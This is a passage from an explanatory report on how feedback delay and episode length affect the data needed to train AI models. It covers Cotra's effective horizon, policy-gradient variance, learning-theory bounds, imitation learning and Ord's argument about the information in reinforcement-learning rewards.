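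Written accounts leave out much of the research process. Research papers rarely describe abandoned attempts or explain why the researcher gave up on them, and reading about other people's decisions gives a model no feedback on its own decisions. Business strategy may also have no compact rules like those of arithmetic. Shah was not fully convinced by the argument either. He put 30% on short horizons, 40% on medium and 10% on long, while the other participant put 50% on short, 20% on medium and 10% on long.

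### How long research takes to give feedback

Cotra described research more fully than any other kind of transformative work. Research contains feedback loops of very different lengths, and the durations below are rough.

| What the researcher wants to know | Usual wait | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this formal proof correct? | Seconds to minutes | Software already checks it |
| Does this code pass its tests? | Seconds to minutes | Run many attempts at once |
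| Does this training method work on a small model? | Half an hour to several days | Stop weak runs early, or predict the result |
| Does it work on a full-size model? | Weeks to months | Extrapolate from smaller models |
| Does this molecule or material behave as expected? | Hours to weeks | Simulate it first, and automate the laboratory |
| Does this drug help patients? | Months to years | Measure early biological signs |
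| Was this the right question to pursue? | Years | Ask experts, or count citations |

Part of the gap between software and the physical world is cost. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) note that a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for a trivial sum, while a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days. They describe a company, Periodic Labs, that plans to have models test ideas in increasingly realistic simulators and run physical experiments only on the ideas that pass. Developers can also divide a long experiment into steps and reward each one against a written list of criteria, although it can be hard to define a correct step.

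Researchers can also save time by not running experiments whose results they can predict. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments, given a description of each experiment and earlier results from the same project. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the previous score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

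Drug trials are harder to replace with faster tests. A tumour that shrinks after a month is a useful early sign, but some drugs shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, so someone eventually has to wait for the survival data. Even if the model is idle during the wait, slow feedback limits training because it produces so few results. A developer can generate millions of attempts at coding problems but can't run millions of drug trials.

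Feedback is worst for choosing research questions. A question's value depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, so a simulator can't supply it. Old questions have known outcomes, but a model's training data probably includes those outcomes.

H concerns the feedback that improves a model's parameters during training. Once trained, a model can also use feedback to improve its work during a project, as a human scientist does, while its parameters stay fixed. The performance of AI researchers is therefore only indirect evidence about H. If a model trained mostly on short-horizon feedback does well at work where results come slowly, that work didn't need a long training horizon.

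### AI researchers in 2026

Mathematics has the quickest feedback loop and some of the most striking results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the November announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The announced proof came through Claude and is written in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean checks every step of a proof, so a model can get feedback on each one. But Lean doesn't show whether a correct step is leading anywhere, so a long proof still requires some judgement about direction, even if a model can make up for weak judgement by trying many directions.

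Chen and colleagues tested agents on problems with a feedback loop of about half an hour. In their main experiment, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received an automatic score based on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours, starting each attempt in a fresh session with a file of notes from earlier ones. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

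For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so the experiment measured the value of fast feedback at least as much as the quality of anyone's ideas. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not change their results, which suggests that the starting point matters little when another attempt takes half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each comparison would need many long runs.

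Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks had a longer feedback loop. A model designed machine learning experiments and interpreted their results, while a second AI system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempts by 24 experts on eight new tasks, measuring how much computation each needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

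The models had weaknesses that fast feedback may have hidden. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was worse at telling a real improvement from luck. Among 540 of the models' final submissions, none contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. The problems were chosen in advance, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes.

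In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test how well AI models judge which research project to pursue. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Most models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

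With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More importantly, nobody knows which proposals would have worked, so the test measures agreement with researchers, which is a proxy for good judgement. Another project, *TastyBench*, asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models were bad at this too, but the project's creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a paper's value.

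### Whether short feedback means faster progress

These results fit the idea that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproducing published research, where there is a known result to aim for, succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly exhausted the benchmark fifteen months later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck inside the company as Claude writes more code, which is at least consistent with checking being harder to automate than writing.

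But quick feedback usually comes with other advantages. Developers can train models on tasks that software can grade, and researchers can build large, precise benchmarks from them. Agents can make hundreds of attempts and keep the best. A model might therefore do better on these tasks even if the speed of feedback didn't affect how much training data it needed. Progress in judging proposals would also be hard to detect in a test with 92 pairs and a ten-point margin of error.

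Jaffe and Sherburn changed only the feedback in four of their tasks, so that the model never saw its score or learned how they calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts had their scores available, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working without scores. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

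Hiding the scores roughly halved both models' efficiency, though with four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the scores and about nine times as efficient without them, so the rate of improvement hardly changed. If slow or missing feedback were holding back progress, this gain should have been smaller without the scores. However, hiding a score for 40 hours of computation is very different from waiting years for one. To run the same comparison on the choice of research questions, someone would have to carry out the rival proposals and wait for the results.

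## What learning theory says about horizon and sample size

In a mathematical model, a theorist can make a task a thousand times longer while holding everything else fixed, which nobody can do with real research projects. As the task gets longer, the number of episodes needed to learn it may stay the same or grow as fast as exponentially, depending on the learning algorithm and how the reward relates to the actions.

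### The variance of a policy gradient

The theoretical case for a horizon multiplier in reinforcement learning rests mainly on a short calculation. An agent picks each action at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, makes every action in an episode more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. Its estimate of the gradient from one episode is

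g = (R − b) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T).

T is the number of actions, R is the outcome reward and b is a baseline, usually an average reward. Each s is the score of one action, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

Making one action more likely makes the alternatives less likely, so a score averages zero over the possible choices. Scores at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each score has variance v, and the reward depends only weakly on any single action, then

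Var(g) ≈ Var(R) × T × v.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) concludes from this argument that the variance grows nearly linearly with T. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* has a related proof sketch in which a longer horizon matters only because it adds noise to the gradient. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, so if the variance rises by a factor of c, the developer needs c times as many episodes to estimate the gradient equally well.

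In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) made the same approximation for language models and checked it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They had the model answer one mathematics question 128 times and measured how far each answer's gradient was from the average. The squared distance grew in proportion to the length of the answer. But the test compared long and short answers to the same question, and longer tasks may differ in other ways. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a response's length and its score can depend on each other, so length alone doesn't determine how the noise changes.

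### Episodes and steps

An artificial example shows how much the result depends on the task. A model makes T choices between A and B. A single parameter sets the log-odds of choosing A at every step, and the model starts at even odds. In the first-choice task, the reward is 1 if the first choice is A and 0 otherwise. In the every-choice task, the reward is the share of the T choices that are A.

The true gradient is 1/4 in both tasks. With a baseline of 1/2, the variance of the estimate from one episode is (T − 1)/16 in the first-choice task, because the scores of the irrelevant choices add only noise. In the every-choice task, the variance stays at about 1/8 as T grows. The sum of the scores varies more in a longer episode, but the reward varies less because it is an average over more choices, and the two effects cancel.

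The table gives the experience needed to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true gradient.

| Task | Choices per episode | Episodes needed | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first choice counts | 100 | 9,900 | 1 million |
| Only the first choice counts | 1,000 | 99,900 | 100 million |
| Every choice counts | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Every choice counts | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |

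Making episodes ten times longer multiplies the total steps by ten when every choice matters, and by a hundred when only the first one does. Training compute grows with the number of steps because the model has to run at each one.

Cotra's formula resembles the every-choice task in that the number of data points doesn't depend on H. If that number also had to grow with H, lengthening the horizon from 32 seconds to a year would multiply training compute by about 10¹² instead of 10⁶. Epoch cites gradient variance as theoretical support for the horizon multiplier, arguing that reducing the variance takes proportionally more samples. In the calculation above, those samples are episodes, so the argument taken literally supports a multiplier that grows much faster with H than Cotra's.

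### Why there is no universal multiplier

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, writes that the variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier". It depends on how the scores vary together, on the baseline and on which episodes the model tends to produce. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang uses the simple rule to estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one. That figure requires the simple assumptions to hold and measures noise as variance. If noise were measured as standard deviation, the ratio would be ten times worse.

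A baseline can remove a lot of noise. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average squared reward is 0.9, but subtracting a baseline of 0.9 from every reward reduces it to 0.09, so the developer needs roughly a tenth as many episodes. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain that this doesn't bias the gradient because scores average zero, and multiplying them by a constant still gives an average of zero. A common baseline for language models is the mean reward of other attempts at the same prompt. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives a better baseline for responses of different lengths, the mean reward weighted by response length. However, a single baseline for the whole episode doesn't remove the factor of T.

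A value function can remove that factor too. It is learned, and at every step it predicts the reward still to come. The algorithm credits each action with the change in the prediction that follows it. In the first-choice task, a perfect value function's prediction would change after the first choice and then stay constant. The algorithm would multiply all the later scores by zero, so the length of the episode would no longer matter. But Zhang describes learning a value function as notoriously hard for language models, and an inaccurate one biases the gradient.

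Another remedy is to leave out rewards that an agent earned before taking an action, since the action can't have caused them. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) says that this makes the variance independent of the horizon in problems with discounting, while the variance of REINFORCE grows as a power of the horizon. When the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to leave out, so any benefit has to come from the discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its value. Discounting then reduces the noise by giving the reward almost no weight, which doesn't help if early actions matter.

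He and colleagues instead reduce the weight of long responses when averaging gradients. On an arithmetic puzzle, their method needed 375 updates to reach the accuracy that a standard method reached in 1,000. They found it useful to keep some extra weight on long responses, because these sometimes contain more to learn from.

The noise can also grow faster than linearly. The model that generates an episode often differs slightly from the one in training, because the two run on different software or the parameters have since changed. Developers can correct for this by weighting each episode by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. Han and Hu note that this ratio is a product over all the tokens, so in long agent transcripts it can span several orders of magnitude, and a few episodes can dominate the average. If each token's ratio differs from 1 by about 1% in a random direction,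 one standard deviation of the product over 100,000 tokens is a factor of more than 20. Correcting each token separately is more stable, but the algorithm then optimizes only an approximation to the real objective.

T is also a count of decisions, whereas H is in subjective seconds. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) considers control tasks of fixed duration and shows that, when the environment is random, the variance grows without bound as the interval between actions shrinks to zero. Halving the interval doubles the relevant term. If the agent in Cotra's blank-frame Atari example had to choose an action in every blank frame, REINFORCE might need twice as many episodes, each with twice as many steps, which would quadruple the total number of steps instead of doubling it. For language models, it is unclear whether a decision is a turn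 or a token. Zhang cites coding agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, so T could be either number.

Salimans and colleagues recommended a different algorithm, evolution strategies, for long episodes. It comes close to carrying out Cotra's definition of H. The algorithm makes small random changes to the parameters, runs an episode with each changed version and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored best. The randomness enters once per episode, through the parameters, so the variance has no factor of T. If their rewards vary by the same amount, longer tasks therefore need no more episodes, and total steps grow linearly with T. However, the number of updates can grow with the number of parameters, although Salimans and colleagues argue that the problem's difficulty matters more than the network's size. On most Atari games, evolution strategies needed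 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard algorithm to match its final performance.

### Small problems with bounded rewards

Theorists have also studied how many episodes an ideal algorithm would need. They usually work with tabular problems, in which the states and actions are few enough for the algorithm to keep separate statistics on each. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the horizon, even if the total reward in an episode can't exceed 1.

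Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* Their algorithm comes within a chosen margin ε of the best policy after a number of episodes that depends on the horizon only through its logarithm, which doubles when an episode goes from 100 steps to 10,000.

The algorithm achieves this by reusing experience. A record of what happened when an agent took action a in state s is relevant to every policy that would take a in s, so the algorithm can join recorded steps into simulated episodes for policies it has never run. It searches a finite set of policies, large enough to contain a nearly optimal one for any problem of that size. The number of episodes needed to compare N policies this way depends on log N. N grows as a power of the horizon, so log N grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

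This algorithm takes exponential time, and its requirements rise steeply with the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found a practical one that needs about

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes for S states and A actions, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.01, that is 20 million episodes whether each lasts 100 steps or 10,000. The total number of steps rises from 2 billion to 200 billion. The first term, SA/ε², is also the minimum for problems that last only one step, so when ε is small a long horizon adds almost nothing to the number of episodes.

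The result depends on the bound on total reward. If every step could earn up to 1, and the developer still wanted the total to be within a fixed ε of the best, the relative precision would have to be T times finer, and the first term would grow with T². The result also requires the rules of the environment to stay the same from step to step. If they can change, the agent has more to learn in a longer episode, and the number of episodes grows with T again.

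These guarantees are of little use for a language model, whose state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. An algorithm that needs episodes in proportion to S would never finish, and because longer tasks have more states, the bound still depends on the horizon through S. Neural networks get around this by treating similar states alike, which the theorems leave out. The theorems do establish that a task doesn't need more episodes merely because it is long, so in these small problems total steps grow roughly linearly with the horizon, as in Cotra's formula.

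### Learning from demonstrations

Language models get most of their training from imitation, not trial and error. In behaviour cloning, a model learns to predict an expert's next action from records of the expert's work. Next-token prediction is the same procedure applied to text.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revisit Ross and Bagnell's (2010) result that an imitator's errors can compound. Suppose the imitator makes the wrong choice in a share ε of the situations the expert encounters. A wrong choice can lead to a situation that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the imitator may keep failing until the episode ends. The imitator has T chances to go wrong, and each error can lose up to T steps' worth of reward, so the total loss can reach about εT². At one error in 10,000 steps, the loss is up to 1 point out of 100 on a 100-step task and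 up to 100 points out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step task.

Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needn't depend on the horizon at all. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the loss is at most

8R × log(2N/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the imitator could learn and n is the number of demonstrations. T doesn't appear.

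The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. Consider a policy that departs from the expert at some point in 1% of episodes. Each demonstration has a 1% chance of exposing it, so the probability that it fits 1,000 demonstrations perfectly is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The probability is the same whether an episode has ten steps or ten million. A policy that departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of episodes loses less than 1% of R on average, however badly it behaves afterwards.

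The result has three conditions:

- The total reward has to stay bounded as the task gets longer. If it grows with T, so does the number of demonstrations, and with experts whose choices vary the number can grow with T².
- The set of possible policies can't grow with T. Language models meet this condition reasonably well because they use the same parameters at every step. A separate policy for each step would bring back a factor of T.
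- One of the possible policies has to match the expert exactly. If even the best one makes errors at some rate per step, the loss from those errors can grow with the horizon, and more demonstrations won't remove it.

Foster and colleagues tested the result by training imitators on episodes of different lengths. With the total reward held constant, longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss for a simulated walker or for the Atari game Beamrider. The loss did increase with episode length when a model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences need a more complicated policy, so this task breaks the second condition.

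If the conditions held for real work, a model could learn year-long projects from about as many records as hour-long ones. Each record would be much longer, so the number of tokens would still grow in proportion to project length, but nobody would have to wait a year for feedback on the model's own attempts. The third condition is doubtful, since no model is likely to match a human expert exactly. Records of long projects, such as research papers, are also usually incomplete.

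### How far ahead an agent has to search

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses Cotra's term for a different quantity, roughly the number of steps an agent has to look ahead to find the best next action. The paper defines it through a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, completes each sequence m times with random actions and keeps the first action of the best sequence. The algorithm then repeats this for the next step. With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²·Aᵏ·m steps in total. The effective horizon is k + log_A m, so the total equals T² × A^(effective horizon).

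If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, an algorithm may have to try about half of all A^T sequences to find it, where A is the number of possible actions and T is the number of steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, that would take about 10²⁵ steps in total. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 200 million steps. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

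Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 game environments with between 10 and 200 steps, then gave PPO and DQN five million steps on each. PPO found the best policy in 95 and DQN in 117. Among the environments each algorithm solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. For each algorithm, the bound also correctly classified 86% of environments as solved or unsolved.

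The worst-case bound depends only on T and A, and its correlations were just 0.24 and 0.15. It classified 63% of environments correctly for PPO and 76% for DQN, barely better than the 61% and 75% from predicting success every time. Within this range, episode length was a poor predictor of how hard an environment was to learn.

Delay alone doesn't lengthen this kind of effective horizon much. Laidlaw and colleagues consider an environment where every correct action earns a point, then move all the points to the end of the episode. The effective horizon stays short because sequences with more correct actions still score higher on average, even when random actions follow. It becomes as long as the episode only when a single sequence of actions earns any reward.

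The measure covers only deterministic environments with a limited set of actions, and it ignores generalization from one state to similar ones. Calculating it exactly requires a complete map of the environment, so nobody can do this for a task like running a company. The results are still a reason to doubt forecasts that infer how hard training will be from duration alone.

### Finding a first success

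The variance formula assumes that some attempts succeed. If all the attempts at a task fail, they all receive the same reward, and subtracting the group's average leaves zero, so REINFORCE learns nothing, however many failures it averages.

Suppose a task has T steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the attempt. The chance of success is p^T, so the agent needs 1/p^T attempts on average for its first success.

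| Steps | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 attempts | 1.1 attempts | 1.0 attempts |
| 100 | 38,000 attempts | 2.7 attempts | 1.1 attempts |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts | 23,000 attempts | 2.7 attempts |

The data requirement here grows much faster than linearly with the horizon. At p = 0.99, going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the number of attempts needed by more than 8,000, and each attempt takes ten times as many steps.

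*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language-model agents and addresses it by having the model list subgoals before it acts. Subgoals help most when the trainer can check each one and restart from the last success. At p = 0.99, ten subgoals of 100 steps then take about 2,700 steps, compared with 23 million for attempts at the whole 1,000-step task. An agent trained only on nearby goals may also get better at reaching distant ones, which *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls horizon generalization.

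Success on real tasks is usually more likely than p^T implies. A programmer can make dozens of mistakes and still finish, because failed tests reveal the mistakes and most are reversible. Success then depends on how often the agent makes errors that it fails to notice or can't undo. Earlier training affects that rate. If practice on short tasks raises p from 0.99 to 0.999, the first success on a 1,000-step task takes about three attempts instead of 23,000. A fixed multiplier for horizon length can't represent this, because the amount of data needed to learn the same long task depends heavily on what the model can already do.

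## How much a model can learn from one episode

Even an agent that succeeds regularly gets very little information from a single verdict of success or failure. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) that the move from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning has cut the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The reduction grows with the length of the episode, so Ord reaches something like Cotra's horizon multiplier through a different argument.

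### Bits per token and bits per episode

A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits. Language models choose among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so identifying the next one takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely, which is Ord's upper limit for next-token prediction. A model that has already learned how common each token is can gain about 11 bits, and one that can also use the preceding text can gain much less. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training.

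Ord checked this against GPT-4, which he puts at about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training data. At 30 bits per parameter, GPT-4 would have 3 bits of storage per token. But networks don't seem to use all of that storage. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only about 0.2 bits per token.

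When the only reward is for success or failure, the information in one episode depends on the success rate p:

I(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

An episode's success or failure provides at most 1 bit of information on average, at a success rate of 50%. If the agent nearly always succeeds, the average is lower because successes are expected and failures are rare. The table shows how many times more information next-token prediction offers per token, using Ord's figure of 3 bits.

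| Success rate | Bits per episode | Ratio at 10,000 tokens per episode | Ratio at 1,000,000 tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 90% | 0.47 | 64,000 | 6.4 million |
| 99% | 0.08 | 370,000 | 37 million |

Ord used rough figures of 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, and 1 million tokens for agents on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. With 0.2 bits per token instead of 3, all the ratios would be 15 times smaller, but those in the top row would still be 2,000 and 200,000.

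A success rate of 10% gives as many bits as one of 90%, and 1% gives as many as 99%, so hard tasks are as uninformative as easy ones. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes a toy case in which a model has to memorize a random number between 1 and N. If N is 1,024, showing the model the answer provides 10 bits. Telling it only whether its first guess is right provides 0.011 bits on average, and the model needs an average of about 500 guesses even if it never repeats one. The post's 60 training runs agreed with the prediction that the number of episodes needed would grow in proportion to N with a right-or-wrong reward, but would not if the model saw the answer.

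The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has concluded that pretraining must raise a model's success rate well above zero before reinforcement learning can do much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) disputes much of the argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient, but accepts this point.

### Information and noise

Suppose a skill takes a fixed number of bits to learn and each episode provides at most one bit. The minimum number of episodes then stays the same as episodes get longer, but the compute per episode grows in proportion to its length. Cotra's formula has the same linear relationship, with data points in place of episodes.

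However, Ord's figure is an upper limit on information, whereas effective horizon length also depends on noise. Telling apart the two models that succeed 50% and 51% of the time takes 20,000 attempts with each, so answering one yes-or-no question takes about 40,000 bits of outcomes. If someone picks one of the two models at random and runs it once, the outcome provides only about 0.00007 bits of information about which model it was, and the rest of the bit reflects chance.

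*Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how much information an episode's total reward gives about the parameters of the agent that earned it. This measure is much closer to Cotra's definition than the reward's entropy is, because it excludes variation in reward that comes from luck.

An unreliable grader also keeps what the model can learn below the ceiling. If the agent succeeds half the time and the grader is right 55% of the time, each verdict still contains one bit, but only 0.007 bits of it concern whether the attempt succeeded. A perfect grader would provide about 140 times as much information, which is close to the hundredfold increase in attempts that the formula for comparing two models gives for the unreliable grader.

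So the bit count can greatly understate the data a task needs. It also doesn't account for whether longer episodes make each reward harder to interpret, which is why the variance calculation for REINFORCE can give a multiplier that grows faster than episode length.

### What a bit is worth

The bit count can also understate how much a model learns from a reward, because some bits are far more useful than others. Ord acknowledges this, contrasting whether a task succeeded with the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes this its main objection. Most of the many bits from next-token prediction concern details that don't affect whether the model completes a task, while the one bit from a reward is about what the developer wants.

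The essay's best evidence is a comparison with fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning gives the model a loss on every token, so by the bit count it should be far more efficient than a policy gradient on the same kind of attempts, but in practice it works less well. The essay also notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, although it gives no measurements and is explicitly speculative.

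A given number of bits does not produce a fixed improvement in performance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that picking the best of eight training runs introduces at most three bits of information about what the grader rewards, but adds that even one bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. A few bits may similarly make a large difference to a pretrained model if it already has several ways of tackling a problem and only needs to learn which to use.

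This would explain how reinforcement learning has achieved so much with so little information. Thinking Machines calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Pretraining on ten trillion tokens, at one bit each, would provide about two million times as much. The same explanation implies that reinforcement learning will struggle when a model has a lot to learn, as the older game-playing systems did.

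Ord's own explanation is that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but he expects it to produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came from predicting text on every subject. If he is right, a few bits of information might be enough to learn each long-horizon skill, but a transformative model would need many such skills, and developers would have to train more of them separately.

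### How small an update can be

If reinforcement learning provides few bits of information, a model shouldn't need to change much to absorb them. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter, whose size is set by its rank. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the smallest adapter (rank 1) has about 3 million. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt, so even the smallest adapter should have enough capacity. It performed as well as training all the parameters. In supervised training on large datasets, however, small adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind.

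The bit count predicts this, but a follow-up raises doubts about whether it is the reason. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (a 2026 student report from Stanford), Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three kinds of feedback: one reward per answer, one per reasoning step, and one per token from a stronger model. If the amount of information determined the necessary adapter size, the denser rewards should have needed larger adapters, but across 54 runs, rank-1 adapters matched full training with all three.

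The test wasn't very demanding. Each run had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens in total, and even the smallest adapter may have had room to store everything in them. Denser feedback didn't produce better results, though. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52% with one reward per answer, but only to 43% with one per token. The per-token reward was for imitating the stronger model, not for being correct, so some of the extra information was not about correctness.

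Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the update much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, which adjusted Qwen2.5-7B through fixed random matrices. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83%.

The training consisted of three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, which makes 90,000 episodes and up to 90,000 bits of reward. The finished update holds at most 208 bits. Most of the feedback must therefore have been repetition or noise, and the size of the update is a poor guide to the number of episodes needed to find it.

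How much the model learned is less clear. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers. Their paper also cites another team's GSM8K score of 88% for the same model before training, so some of the gain may come from how the model was prompted. On six harder benchmarks, training 196 parameters produced 87% of the improvement from full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on similar problems. All of these tasks were mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to run a year-long project by training only 26 bytes of parameters.

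### Getting more than one bit

The one-bit limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards. Thinking Machines gives a more general limit for policy gradients. The action scores depend only on what the model did, so any information the gradient adds about which behaviour earns rewards must come from the reward minus its baseline. If this difference can take B different values, it contains at most log₂ B bits.

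A reward with 100 levels could provide up to 6.6 bits per episode. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could provide up to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The limit doesn't rise with the length of the episode. Over a million-token episode, a rate of 3 bits per token would provide about 94,000 times as much information as even the full 32 bits.

Feedback within the episode raises the limit. In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to each token, so the information can grow with the number of tokens. *SRPO* (2026) reports that such methods match sparse-reward training with 10 to 100 times fewer updates. The teacher has to be better than the student, though in *SRPO* the teacher is the same model with reflections on its attempts added to its input. An algorithm that learns to predict how its surroundings will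 respond could also get more from each episode, since the one-bit limit doesn't cover what the algorithm observes during the episode.

Developers can also choose episodes whose results they can't predict. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained language models on choices between pairs of responses, selecting pairs partly by how informative each choice was likely to be. With fewer than 20,000 choices, and without shortening the responses, they matched a standard method that used 200,000. Other changes to the algorithm contributed to this reduction. They extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, which is far beyond their data.

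### Ord's comparison of training and inference

In a companion essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord also looks for signs of inefficiency in published results by comparing reinforcement learning compute with inference compute, which a trained model uses to answer. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, using 100 times more inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

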